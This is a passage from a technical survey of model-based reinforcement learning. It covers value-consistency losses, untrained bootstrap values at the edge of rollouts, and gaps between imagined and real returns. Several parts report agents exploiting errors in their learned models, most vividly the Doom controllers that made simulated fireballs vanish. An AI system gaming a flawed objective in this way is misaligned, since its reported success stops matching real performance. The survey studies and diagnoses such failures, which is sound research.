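One loss trained the taken action's value in the simulated state to match the current estimate for the real state. It was the closest of these losses to Rezende and colleagues' penalty, and it made the agent worse. Yue and colleagues suspect that it conflicts with ordinary value learning. Suppose the current estimate is 6 and the real n-step return is 8. Value learning raises the real state's estimate towards 8, while the matching loss holds the simulated state's estimate at 6. Because one network computes both estimates, the matching loss slows the correction. Using the real return as the target for both removes the conflict.

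Real returns alone don't explain the gain. Replacing the matching loss with more of the ordinary value loss, in two variants with larger batches, lowered the score to 27.2% and 17.6%.

The full method also made the values of simulated states more accurate, as measured against the returns the agent went on to receive. Errors fell on all six control tasks that Yue and colleagues tried. On Atari, they fell by an average of 36% on 16 games and were similar on the rest. The advantage in reward on the control tasks was smaller. The method scored 745 after 100,000 steps, against 700 for SPR, and the medians after 500,000 steps were 934 and 920.

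### Agreement on purely imagined data

All the losses so far need a recorded trajectory. Farquhar and colleagues' self-consistency loss makes the model and the value function agree on trajectories that the model generates, so it can use any actions. The version that worked best is

$$L_{\text{direct}}=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\left(\mathrm{sg}\left(\hat r_{k+1}+\gamma V(h_{k+1})\right)-V(h_k)\right)^2$$

Dyna minimises the same loss but changes only the value function. Self-consistency also passes the gradient through $h_k$ into the model steps that produced it. If $V(h_1)$ is 4 and the target is 6, both methods raise the value of $h_1$, and self-consistency also changes the model so that it predicts a state with a higher value. The reward predictor gets no gradient from this loss and learns only from real rewards.

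Farquhar and colleagues compared this direct version with two others that route the gradient differently. One lets the gradient through both sides, which risks the all-zero solution described earlier. The other stops the gradient at $V(h_k)$ and changes only the target. In small random problems, the direct version learned the values of a fixed policy faster than Dyna did. The two-sided version was ineffective, and the target-only version was harmful.

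Farquhar and colleagues then added each loss to Muesli, an agent with a MuZero-type model, and ran each resulting agent five times on each of six games: five Atari games and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The direct version improved learning in five of the six. Dyna consistently made the agent worse, which surprised them because Dreamer had already succeeded on Atari by training on imagined rollouts.

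This failure matters for any agent that trains its critic in a value-equivalent model. MuZero's loss trains the model only on recorded action sequences, and imagined rollouts depart from those sequences. Dreamer's model is more constrained because it must predict observations as well as rewards. The improvement from the direct version, which also uses imagined rollouts, suggests that the model caused the failure and needed to change along with the values.

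Choosing the rollout's actions with the current policy worked considerably better than replaying the recorded ones. With further randomisation of these actions and rollouts that started from slightly altered latent states, the loss modestly improved the median score across all 57 Atari games. It also helped in Go on a small board, with or without search during play.

The self-consistency loss does not protect against wrong rewards. When Farquhar and colleagues initialized the reward predictor with large random errors, self-consistency deteriorated faster than Dyna. Bad rewards damage the value function in both methods, but with self-consistency they also damage the model's transitions, which further worsens the values.

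### VPFlow and inaccurate states

*VPFlow* goes furthest in dropping the requirement that simulated states resemble real ones. It learns to reach goals from a fixed dataset, with a reward of −1 for every step before the goal. If a recorded trajectory reached a goal g after d more steps, the return is known exactly:

$$R=-\frac{1-\gamma^{d}}{1-\gamma}$$

For three steps and γ = 0.9, R is −2.71. The program rolls the model forward along the recorded actions and trains the value at every simulated state on this return:

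$$L_{\text{VP}}=\frac{1}{H+1}\sum_{k=0}^{H}\left(V(h_{t+k},g)-R_{t+k}\right)^2$$

The gradient reaches the encoder, the model and the value function. The target contains no learned value, so errors in the value function can't feed back into the target. This works because the program can treat any state that a trajectory later reached as a goal and count the steps to it, but most tasks have no such formula.

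On 17 datasets with numerical observations, VPFlow reached the goal in 63.2% of attempts on average, compared with 32.9% for the best of five methods without a model. On 13 datasets with images, the figures were 37.6% and 27.5%. The value loss accounts for only part of these results, because VPFlow also searches for good actions at every decision. Without the search, its average over all 30 datasets dropped from 52.1% to 28.0%. Replacing this search with one directly over actions, which more easily strays from the recorded behaviour, lowered the average to 10.0%.

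A comparison on four datasets better isolates the effect of the model's training. One model learned to predict values and the other to match encoded states, with everything else unchanged. State matching reduced the error in the next latent state by a factor of between ten and a hundred million, but the success rate didn't improve on any dataset, and on one it fell from 78.4% to 28.0%.

On another dataset, success fell from 79.2% to zero, but the comparison is unfair to state matching. The encoder had collapsed and produced latent states that were easy to predict but useless for control. Methods that match latent states normally include a safeguard against collapse, which this version lacked. The experiment shows that planning can be terrible even when state error is small, but a state-matching model with such a safeguard might have done much better.

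The value-trained model usually had the smaller value errors, although its latent states were further from the encoded real ones. The planner only has to rank possible futures correctly, and two latent states can be far apart and still have the same value.

### Matching values instead of states

This is favorable for the last state of an imagined rollout, because the agent takes no further action there and only the state's value enters the return.

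Before the end of the rollout, a simulated state can have the right value but lack the information the policy needs to choose an action. Suppose two corridors are both worth 5, but the robot has to turn left in one and right in the other. If the model represents both by the same state, it can predict the value correctly, but the policy can't choose the correct turn. MuZero's policy loss helps because the simulated state must also predict which action the search chose. Yue and colleagues' comparison of all the action values has a similar effect.

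Values also make poor targets before the agent has learned them. In a task with rare rewards, a critic that predicts zero everywhere gives the model nothing to learn from. Partly for this reason, Yue and colleagues add a loss on latent states, as do Voelcker and colleagues in both of their papers. VPFlow doesn't need this loss because its targets are correct from the start, so its success is limited evidence about agents whose value function and model have to improve together.

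### Where the squared penalty belongs

Rezende and colleagues' penalty has a target like IterVAML's, but it trains the value function for simulated states instead of the model.

| Loss | Target for the simulated value | Data | What the gradient changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Recorded rewards plus a value from search | Recorded trajectories | Encoder, model and value function |
| IterVAML | Value of the real state | Recorded trajectories | Model and its encoder |
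| Yue and colleagues | Real return for the taken action, real-state values for the others | Recorded trajectories | Encoder, model and value function |
| Farquhar and colleagues, direct version | Predicted reward plus predicted next value | Imagined trajectories | Transition model and value function |
| *VPFlow* | Exact return to a goal | Recorded trajectories | Encoder, model and value function |
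| Rezende and colleagues | Value of the real state | Recorded trajectories | Value function for simulated states |

Rezende and colleagues don't make clear whether the gradient should continue from that value function into the model. Stopping it there would mean the model learns only from observed outcomes. If the gradient does reach the model, the penalty becomes a form of value-aware model learning, which might help when the model is too small to predict everything.

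The poor result for the similar loss in Yue and colleagues' experiment is a reason for caution, but it doesn't apply directly. Their agent never bootstrapped from a simulated value, so the experiment could measure only the loss's effect on the encoder and on the value estimates for real states. Rezende and colleagues also use a separate value function for simulated states, which reduces the conflict that Yue and colleagues suspected. Even so, Yue and colleagues' result supports trying real returns as the target wherever the recorded policy is close enough to the current one.

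The penalty also avoids the bias in the two-room example, because the model uses the recorded z at every step when it retraces a trajectory. The simulated and real states therefore belong to the same outcome.

Adding the same penalty to Dreamer would be riskier. Dreamer's model samples its own latent states, so a rollout could include a charger when the recorded room had none. The penalty would then pull the values of both rooms towards 6, and since Dreamer has only one critic, the values of real rooms would change too. Averaging the critic's values over many samples before comparing them with the real-state value would stop the penalty from pushing all the samples to be alike, but it would still guarantee only that their average value is right.

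## Experiments on values that are used but never trained

A loss that makes the model and value function agree can correct a simulated value only where a recorded trajectory or a later simulated step supplies a target. Several groups have traced failures to values that have no target. In these cases, the critic assigns a value to a state or action it has never trained on, that value is used in the target for another state, and the error spreads.

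### States at the edge of reach

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found this failure in agents that learn from a fixed dataset. Each agent trains a model on the data, generates k-step rollouts from recorded states, and updates its critic on every transition with the one-step target $r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))$. The critic trains only on states from which the agent takes a simulated action, so the last state of a rollout is used in a target but gets no update.

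This is usually harmless because the last state of one rollout also appears in the middle of another. But suppose a robot moves along a line by at most 1 per step, the recorded positions run from 0 to 10, and rollouts start from recorded positions and last 5 steps. The robot can then reach a position above 14 only at the last step, whatever its policy. Sims and colleagues call a state edge-of-reach if some policy reaches it at step k and no policy reaches it at any step from 1 to k − 1.

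Discounting removes little of the error in an untrained value. With γ = 0.99 and k = 5, 96% of the error reaches the first simulated state. Untrained values can be too high or too low, but the policy learns to choose actions with high values, so it moves toward the states whose values the critic overestimates most. Sims and colleagues call this "bootstrapping from the void".

They tested the explanation by removing model error altogether. They replaced the learned model with the real simulator and kept everything else the same, including the short rollouts. The comparison method was MOBILE, a leading agent that penalises transitions about which its learned models disagree. With the real simulator there is no disagreement, so this penalty is zero, as are those of its main rivals. The scores below are averages over three datasets per simulated robot, on a scale where 100 is expert performance:

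| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, real simulator | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, real simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

RAVL is their remedy, described below. A perfect model ruined MOBILE on two of the three robots.

In another test, with a learned model and no penalty, the critic's values grew beyond $10^{10}$. At γ = 0.99, real returns of that size would need rewards of about $10^8$ per step. The rewards in the rollouts were below 10 and close to the true ones, so wrong reward predictions can't explain the growth.

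The most direct evidence came from a small navigation problem in which the agent moves in a plane and the model is exact. The only change from ordinary learning is that rollouts stop after 10 steps instead of 30. Performance rose at first, but the policy later began to move toward places it had never tried, and after about 160 rounds of training it reached edge-of-reach states and collapsed. When Sims and colleagues inserted the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, the agent learned the task.

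With a perfect model, rollouts would not need to stop after a few steps, and full-length episodes would have no edge states. The test is therefore more a diagnosis than a realistic setting. It still matters in practice, because improving a model without changing the rollout length moves towards the same failure. On one Walker2d dataset, blending the learned model with the real simulator made an older penalty-based method fail as accuracy increased, even with the penalty's weight retuned.

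### Taking the lowest of several critics

RAVL, short for Reach-Aware Value Learning, trains N critics and uses the lowest of their values in every target:

$$Q^n(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\min_{i=1,\dots,N}Q^i(s',\pi(s'))$$

Critics that have trained on a state tend to give it similar values. At an edge-of-reach state, each critic extrapolates differently, so the lowest value is well below the average. The target uses the lowest value, so the policy no longer favors that state. For example, if three critics give a state they have trained on 5.0, 5.1 and 4.9, the target uses 4.9. If they give an edge-of-reach state 9, 4 and 1, it uses 1. In the navigation problem, the critics' values did differ much more at edge-of-reach states, and RAVL worked about as well as inserting the correct values.

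With learned models, RAVL scored slightly lower than MOBILE, averaging 77 over 12 datasets to MOBILE's 80, so its advantage is that it still works when the model gets better. Sims and colleagues retuned one RAVL setting for the real simulator, whereas the penalty methods had no settings left to tune.

They also suggest that the older penalties worked by accident, because models disagree most in states far from the data, and edge-of-reach states also lie there. One such penalty correlated only modestly with the disagreement among RAVL's critics, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.49 on three datasets.

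The evidence for Dreamer-type agents is weaker. Adding RAVL to a version of DreamerV2 for fixed datasets raised the average score across eight datasets of camera images from 35.5 to 37.6, a small increase compared with the variation between runs. The gains were mainly on datasets that cover few situations, as the explanation predicts, and scores fell on two datasets that were more varied.

Longer rollouts are the other remedy, because they give the untrained last value less weight. Ni and colleagues justify their long rollouts by extending the analysis of edge-of-reach states.

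### The same gap in a recurrent rollout

Like the value of an edge-of-reach state, the last value in the algorithm of Rezende and colleagues is used but never trained. The last state can differ even more from the states used in training, because a recurrent state can contain some information about how many steps have passed. If it does, every last state is new to the simulated value function $V_h$, even when it describes a common situation.

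The value-consistency penalty keeps the value at a rollout's end consistent with real states in common situations, because recorded trajectories contain those situations. It can't supply a target for a true edge-of-reach state, one whose value is used but never trained. The critic trains at the starting points of rollouts, and any recorded state can be a starting point, so an edge-of-reach state can't be in the data and has no real-state value to compare with.

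The test with the real simulator shows the limit of the consistency penalty. If the model is exact and the agent sees the full state, the simulated and real states on a recorded trajectory are identical. A single critic gives them the same value, so the penalty is zero even while the values at the edge explode. An agent that can still act can do better by collecting new data at the edge.

### Hallucinated values

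An edge-of-reach state can really occur, but the rollouts reach it too late to train its value. A faulty model can also predict states that cannot occur. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, call the arbitrary values of such states hallucinated, and use the same word for the values of states so rare that the critic has barely trained on them. They hypothesize that learning suffers when an agent moves the values of real states towards the values of simulated ones.

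To test it, they compared ways of updating values in Dyna. A model can run forwards from a real state, or backwards to predict which states and actions could have led there. In either direction, the agent can use one-step targets or add up all the rewards along the path:

| Update rule | Value that changes | Value used in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards, one-step | Each state along the path | The next simulated state |
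| Forwards, multi-step | The real state at the start | The last simulated state |
| Backwards, one-step | Each simulated earlier state | The state that follows it, often simulated |
| Backwards, multi-step | Each simulated earlier state | The real state where the path began |

Only the last rule always takes its target from a real state. The one-step backward rule can go wrong when a path leaves the real states and comes back to them, because it then updates a real state from a simulated one. This can't happen when the path is only one step long, so the researchers included a fifth rule that limits paths to one step.

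Their test environment, Borderworld, is a 42-by-42 grid with a reward of 1 at a goal in the middle and a border that the agent can't enter. They gave the agent a model whose only error was to predict that it could move into the border, and they set all values to 1 at the start. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent stands beside the border, five moves from the goal. Heading for the goal is worth $0.9^4$, or about 0.66. Moving into the border seems to be worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the agent tries to enter it. Because the agent never gets in, real experience never corrects the border's value.

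In 30 runs of 250,000 steps, the three rules that can update real states from simulated ones learned a little and then stalled, with high values in the cells next to the border. Both rules that use only real states in their targets learned to reach the goal. With the one-step rules, the border's values fell over time because simulated paths lead out of the border as well as into it, but they fell too slowly to help.

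Aminmansour and colleagues designed Borderworld to produce the problem, so they also tested the rules on three standard tasks with models learned from data. On two of them, catching falling objects and crossing a field with puddles, the first three rules did worse than learning without a model. On the third, balancing a pole, only the multi-step forward rule failed to beat learning without a model. The multi-step backward rule did best overall. That fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because this rule also passes reward information back over many steps at once. On the puddle task, the fifth rule, which avoids hallucinated targets but goes back only one step, did worse than learning without a model.

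Updating the model during training did not remove the problem. An agent drawn to a state whose hallucinated value is too high may eventually collect enough data there to correct the model, but it stays away from a state whose hallucinated value is too low and so never collects the data needed to correct it.

The multi-step forward rule is the closest of these to training on imagined rollouts, although Rezende and colleagues and Dreamer also train on the states in between. A backward model is hard to use here instead because it predicts what came before under the policy that collected the data, whereas a policy needs to learn what its own actions lead to.

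A value-consistency penalty could help in this case. Suppose a recorded trajectory includes a push against the border. When the model retraces it, the simulated agent enters the border while the real agent stays in the cell beside it. The penalty would pull the border's value from 1 towards that cell's 0.66. A move into the border would then be worth about 0.59, less than heading for the goal. The penalty can be applied even though the two states differ, because it needs only a real state for the same moment. It would not correct the values of impossible states that the model predicts only after action sequences absent from the recorded data.

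### Scoring a trajectory past its own end

In the third form of the failure, the untrained value is for a moment after the episode ends. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, found this in a DreamerV3 agent that learned small grid tasks one after another. The agent's policy lost old skills even though its model still predicted the old tasks well. Nijjer's remedy was to imagine rollouts from old situations, score them, and train the policy to imitate the best quarter.

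This worked less reliably on LavaGap, where the agent must cross a gap in a strip of lava. In three runs, the agent met the required return in only 27%, 19% and 42% of evaluations after it had learned the task. Episodes last about 10 steps and rollouts last 15, so 99.7% of the imagined trajectories reached the end of an episode within the rollout. The score added the discounted rewards to the discounted value of the rollout's last state, even when the episode had already ended. It therefore included a value for a state after the agent had died or finished, and the model had never trained on such states.

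The selection was close to random. The chance that the score ranked a good trajectory above a bad one was between 0.49 and 0.56, and 10% to 38% of the trajectories that the policy imitated led into the lava. The continuation predictor was not at fault, since it recognised endings almost perfectly. The score simply didn't use it. (Dreamer's own lambda-return does, so ordinary Dreamer training avoids this particular mistake.)

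The obvious correction, weighting every term by the probability that the episode has lasted that long, caused the opposite error on longer tasks. A trajectory that reaches the goal ends there and gets only its reward, while one that doesn't reach it keeps the critic's value for its last state, which was often too high. The probability of a correct ranking fell to 0.004.

Nijjer therefore put achieved rewards first. With $\hat c_k$ for the predicted probability of continuing after step k, the probability of reaching step t is $p_t=\prod_{k<t}\hat c_k$, and the score is

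$$
\begin{aligned}
R &= \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t p_t\,\hat r_t \\
\text{score} &= 10\cdot\mathbf 1[R>0.3]+R+\gamma^H p_H V(h_H)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first term adds 10 if the imagined rewards exceed 0.3 and nothing otherwise. Returns in these tasks lie between 0 and 1, so an ordinary prediction of later reward cannot outweigh the added 10.

An invented example with γ = 0.99 and H = 15 shows how the three scores differ. One trajectory reaches the goal at step 8 for a reward of 0.9, and the critic gives 0.2 to the meaningless state after it. A second wanders without reward and ends in a state that the critic overrates at 1.1. A third falls into the lava early, and the critic happens to give 1.2 to the state after its end.

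| Trajectory | Ignoring the end | Weighted by survival | Achieved rewards first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 1.00 | 0.83 | 10.83 |
| Wanders | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Falls into the lava | 1.03 | 0 | 0 |

With the new score, the share of evaluations in which the agent met the required return on LavaGap rose to 95%, 100% and 67% in the three runs, all of which retained all four tasks. The ranking test also gave a perfect result, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test labels each trajectory by its imagined outcome and the new score uses the same imagined rewards. The threshold of 0.3 and the bonus of 10 suit tasks with a single reward at the end, and would need rethinking for tasks that give a reward at every step.

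A value-consistency penalty would not have helped on LavaGap. A recorded trajectory stops when the episode ends, so there are no real states after that point. The correct value there is zero, and multiplying by the continuation probability gives zero without any training. A penalty could help with the overrated wandering trajectories if recorded experience included similar wandering and the critic overestimated real states less than simulated ones. Dreamer uses one critic for both, so it may overestimate the real states just as much.

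The same critic may also misdirect ordinary training. With the model frozen, Dreamer's usual policy updates failed to restore a forgotten skill in any of three runs, while imitating the best imagined trajectories restored it in all three. Nijjer lists overoptimistic bootstrap values among the possible causes, but has not tested them.

### Actions that the data do not contain

A critic can be well trained on a state but never trained on the action whose value is used in a target. Suppose the replay buffer records that a robot reached a junction and turned left, but the current policy would turn right. The target for the state before the junction uses the value of turning right, which the robot may never have tried there.

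In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) measured a critic's error on a task where a simulated dog learns to walk. They kept 5% of the transitions out of training and regularly reset the simulator to those states to try the current policy's actions. The critic's error was larger on the held-out transitions than on the training data, and larger still on the current policy's actions. Overestimation also grew when the agent made 8 or 16 critic updates per real step instead of one, even though the agent already used the lower of two critics' estimates, a common safeguard against overestimation.

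Their method, MAD-TD, replaces 5% of each training batch with transitions from a learned model. Each transition starts in a real state and uses the action the current policy would choose there, with the model predicting the reward and next state. At the junction, the critic would learn from a predicted right turn. The model may be slightly wrong, but Voelcker and colleagues argue that its errors are safer than the critic's, because training keeps pushing the policy toward actions that the critic overrates.

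The early overestimation disappeared on the hard dog and humanoid tasks, and the gap between the two kinds of held-out error closed. On the dog tasks, extra updates had stalled or harmed the agent without model data, but with model data its performance improved or held steady over ten runs per task. The benefit almost vanished when the model's transitions used random actions. Much larger shares of model data made the agent worse, apparently because it began to exploit the model's errors.

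MAD-TD provides indirect evidence that a penalty on value differences would not have had the same effect. It already trains its model with a value-matching loss like IterVAML's, and the comparison agent without model-generated data kept this loss but still strongly overestimated its values. This isn't a direct test of the penalty, because the loss trains the model rather than the value function. But both the loss and the penalty can be satisfied when the real and simulated values are equally wrong. If the critic overrates turning right at the real junction and gives the simulated junction the same value, the penalty is zero.

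### When a planner collects the data

Collecting more data usually corrects an overestimated action value, because the agent favors that action and tries it. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)2*, describe why this correction is weak in TD-MPC2, an agent that chooses its real actions by searching through three-step futures in its model. TD-MPC2 also learns a policy, and its critic estimates the value of following that policy. The search usually finds better actions than the policy does, so the replay buffer contains few of the actions the policy would choose.

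They compared the critic's estimates with the average return of 100 real episodes in which the policy acted alone:

| Task | Numbers in each action | Value error |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged robot, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, sliding | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

An error of 2,159% means the critic's estimate was more than 22 times the true value. Four tasks are too few to establish that the number of action dimensions is the cause, but more dimensions leave more room for actions missing from the data.

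The remedy keeps the planner free and constrains the policy. Write μ for the distribution from which the planner drew its action. The policy's loss becomes

$$L_\pi=-\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+\beta\log\mu(a\mid s)\right]$$

The first term favours actions with high values and the second favours variety, as before. The third pulls the policy towards the planner's actions, so the critic's targets depend mostly on actions in the data. The program leaves this term out until the critic's values pass a small threshold, because the planner's actions are not worth copying early in training.

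Overestimation fell sharply on all four tasks. Across humanoid locomotion tasks, with five runs each, the average final return was more than twice that of TD-MPC2. On seven other tasks, the average gain was slight. Lin and colleagues also tried a β one-twentieth as large, and a policy that only imitated the planner and ignored the critic. All three versions did about equally well on the two tasks tested, so keeping the policy close to the data seems to matter much more on those tasks than improving it with the critic.

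A value-consistency penalty would probably add little, because TD-MPC2 already has a stronger version of it. During training, its model starts from a real state and simulates the recorded actions, and the critic learns at each simulated step from a target that includes the recorded reward. The errors in the table arose despite this loss. Each target still ends with the value of an action that the policy would choose but the planner did not. The penalty's target, the real-state value, depends on the same untried action.

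## Measurements of the gap between imagined and real returns

An untrained value or a wrong model can make an agent expect more reward than it gets. A wrong model can do this even when no rollout ends in a predicted value. The simplest way to measure the effect is to run the same policy in the model and in the real environment and compare the returns.

### Doom inside a learned model

The best-known case comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). Their agent played a level of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play, then trained one network to compress each video frame into 64 numbers and a recurrent network to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player dies.

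An evolutionary method then trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside this model, favouring parameters that let the agent survive longest. The method needs only the total score of each simulated episode, so there was no critic or bootstrap value, and the gap between imagined and real scores therefore comes from the model alone.

Early controllers exploited errors in the learned model, moving in ways that kept the simulated monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed. These movements don't have these effects in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could read the recurrent network's whole hidden state, as if a player could see the game engine's memory, which made such movements easy to find. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, describes such an agent as one that "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network".

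Their remedy was to make the model more random. The network predicts several possible next frames with their probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how often it samples the less likely ones. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real episodes:

| Temperature | Imagined score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
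| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the imagined score was more than ten times the real one, and the controllers did slightly worse than random play. At 0.10, the model never sampled a monster firing, whatever the controller did. The controller therefore had nothing to avoid and nothing to learn, which is a different failure from cheating. Such a model is barely exploitable by the formal definition, because it gives nearly every policy the same perfect score and so can't rank them wrongly, but its returns are still wrong by about 1,900 steps.

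The best real score came from a model that was harder than the real game. The gap was smallest at a temperature of 1.30, but the controller trained there survived about 340 fewer steps than the best one, so a small gap is not enough to identify a good policy. Finding the right temperature also requires real episodes, and even at the best setting the real scores had a standard deviation of 556.

### Strong agents with weak models

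Ha and Schmidhuber trained their model once, on random play. Dreamer and similar agents keep collecting data with their latest policy and retraining the model, which should correct many of the errors that the policy exploits. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested how good the model is without this correction.

They reproduced five agents on Pong, where the final score runs from −21 to 21: DreamerV3, DIAMOND, TWISTER, Simulus and STORM. They then froze each agent's final model and trained a new policy from scratch inside it, using the agent's own training method. In a second test, they continued each agent's normal training for half as long again, with the model either still learning or frozen. All the scores below are from the real game:

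| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model | Longer training, model still learning | Longer training, model frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | 1.0 | −21.0 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | 20.8 | 11.4 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | 21.0 | 8.8 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | 14.8 | 18.9 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | 20.4 | 20.0 |

Every new policy lost badly. The pattern extended to the 26 games of a standard Atari benchmark, where the new policy scored lower than the original in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. (DIAMOND would have taken too much computation.)

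To find the problem, Lu and colleagues ran a different policy, trained in the real game, inside the frozen models. Balls disappeared or reversed direction in mid-flight, and paddles vanished or failed to respond to the player's actions. The images looked consistent when each agent's original policy played. The models were apparently adequate for the situations their own agent produced, but an untrained policy produces different ones.

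Lu and colleagues suggest that such a model mainly generates extra data close to what the current policy experiences, while new real data keep correcting the model. The second test supports this only in part. DreamerV3 lost everything it had learned once its model stopped updating, and DIAMOND and TWISTER got worse, but Simulus did not. STORM's existing policy kept its score in the frozen model, even though a new policy learned nothing useful in a model at the same stage of training. Each agent was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

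The study compares real scores with each other, so it measures how well a model works for training policies, not how much reward was predicted for the new policies. Some of those predictions may not have been too high. STORM's new policies scored exactly zero in every test episode of 13 games, including one in which random play averages over 10,000 points. That looks more like a policy stuck on a useless action than one exploiting the model's errors. In Pong, STORM's model responded poorly to actions, which would leave a policy with little to learn from.

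The proposed remedy makes the model pay more attention to the ball. A ball covers so few pixels that an ordinary image loss barely changes when it goes missing. Lu and colleagues add a loss on the ball's region only:

$$L_{\text{ball}}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p\in B}\left(x_p-\hat x_p\right)^2$$

Here B is the set of pixels that show the ball, |B| is the number of pixels in B, and $x_p$ and $\hat x_p$ are the real and predicted values of pixel p. If no ball is visible, the loss is zero. Dividing by |B| gives a small ball as much weight as a large one.

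Lu and colleagues trained models with and without this loss on the same recorded games, then trained policies on the images each model generated. With the loss, the average score in the real game rose from −19.2 to −13.4 with DreamerV3's model, from −9.6 to −1.0 with DIAMOND's, from −20.3 to −8.3 with TWISTER's and from −16.8 to −5.1 with Simulus's. It stayed at −21 with STORM's. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same real-game test to pick the best of three weights for the loss. At the largest weight, policies trained with three of the four models that had improved scored about −21.

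### A small gap in Dream-MPC

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) compared predicted and actual returns directly and found little difference. At every real step, the agent rolls its policy forward in the model to get five candidate action sequences, adjusts each one slightly along the gradient of its predicted return, and carries out the first action of the best sequence. It then observes the result and plans again.

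Spieler and Behnke compared imagined and real returns for an agent built on the first Dreamer, with a horizon of 15 steps. The task was Acrobot Swingup, in which the agent swings up a two-link pendulum whose motion is chaotic. The differences were small across three training runs with ten test episodes each. They conclude that the policy may not be exploiting the model, probably because the horizon is short and the agent replans at each step.

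Both explanations are plausible. In Doom, the controller could exploit the model's errors for up to 2,100 simulated steps, while a plan here covers only 15. Replanning interrupts any plan that depends on several wrong predictions in a row. If a plan relied on making a fireball vanish in the model, the next real frame would still show it, and the new plan would have to account for it.

Replanning protects less against an error that the model repeats. The Borderworld agent described earlier, whose model wrongly predicted that it could walk into the border, could replan after every failed attempt and choose the same move again. A third reason for the small gap may be that one small gradient step keeps the actions close to the policy's own, which resemble those in the training data.

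This result comes from a single task, on which the agent earned only about 147 of a possible 1,000 points. A small difference between predicted and real returns is less reassuring when returns are this low. Spieler and Behnke also don't specify whether the predicted returns include the critic's value for the last state, so the result is weak evidence about bootstrap values.

They measured the critic separately on a harder task, in which a simulated dog runs. TD-MPC2's critic overestimated values early in training and underestimated them at the end. Lin and colleagues had found large overestimates on similar tasks, so the direction of the error is less predictable than their explanation suggests.

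### Success on one benchmark suite, failure on another

Learning can fail completely even when rollouts are a single step long, as Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) found in *Stealing That Free Lunch*.

MBPO, the algorithm from Janner and colleagues' Hopper experiments, trains the SAC algorithm on batches that are up to 95% simulated. Without the simulated data it is plain SAC, so any difference between the two comes from the use of the model. On six simulated robots from OpenAI Gym, MBPO learned faster than SAC and scored higher. On the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar tasks and the same physics engine, MBPO with the same settings never improved on a random policy in six of 15 tasks, while SAC made progress on all six. A second method, ALM, which uses simulated data only to train its policy, failed in the same way.

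Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured the model's error as the length of the error vector divided by the length of the vector it should have predicted. This ratio fell well below 25% on the Gym tasks. It stayed above 25% on the failed tasks and above 100% on the hopping robots, which is worse than predicting zero for everything.

They tried known remedies for overestimated values, for networks that lose their ability to learn, and for inaccurate models. None closed the gap, which they called fundamental. That is a strong claim, given that DreamerV3 also trains on imagined data and does well on the Control Suite.

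A year later, the same researchers, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, found a more ordinary cause, described in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025). MBPO's model predicts the change in the state and the reward together, with one loss for both. Suppose one number in the state typically changes by 10 and the reward is 0.5. In a squared loss, a 10% error in the first adds 1, while ignoring the reward adds only 0.25. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, the model nearly ignored the reward, predicting values close to zero for it.

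Most of the critic's training data came from this model, so the critic learned to predict no reward for anything. This is the opposite of the error in Doom, because here the agent expected too little reward and had no reason to prefer one behaviour to another.

The repair first rescales every predicted quantity so that they all carry similar weight in the loss. It also has the model predict the next state itself instead of the change in state, which made its predictions less uncertain on the failed task. Neither change was enough alone, but together they let MBPO beat SAC on five of seven tasks where MBPO had previously failed, and it kept its strong results on Gym. The two exceptions were both tasks with the hopping robot. The failure therefore came mostly from how this family of algorithms trains its model, not from a limit on learning from simulated data.

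### Disagreement as a warning

All these measurements need real episodes to reveal the error. A warning during the imagined rollout would be more useful, and the usual candidate is disagreement between several predictions of the same quantity.

In the dog-running task, Spieler and Behnke trained five critics and compared their disagreement with each episode's return. The rank correlation was between −0.80 and −0.93, depending on how the agent chose its actions. The correlation with the critic's actual error was weaker, between 0.46 and 0.68, so disagreement was a better sign of a low return than of a wrong value estimate.

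Filos and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, get several predictions from one model and one critic. They roll the model forward for different numbers of steps and estimate the starting state's value each time:

$$\hat V^{(k)}(s_0)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma^{i-1}\,\hat r_i+\gamma^k V(h_k),\qquad k=0,1,\dots,n$$

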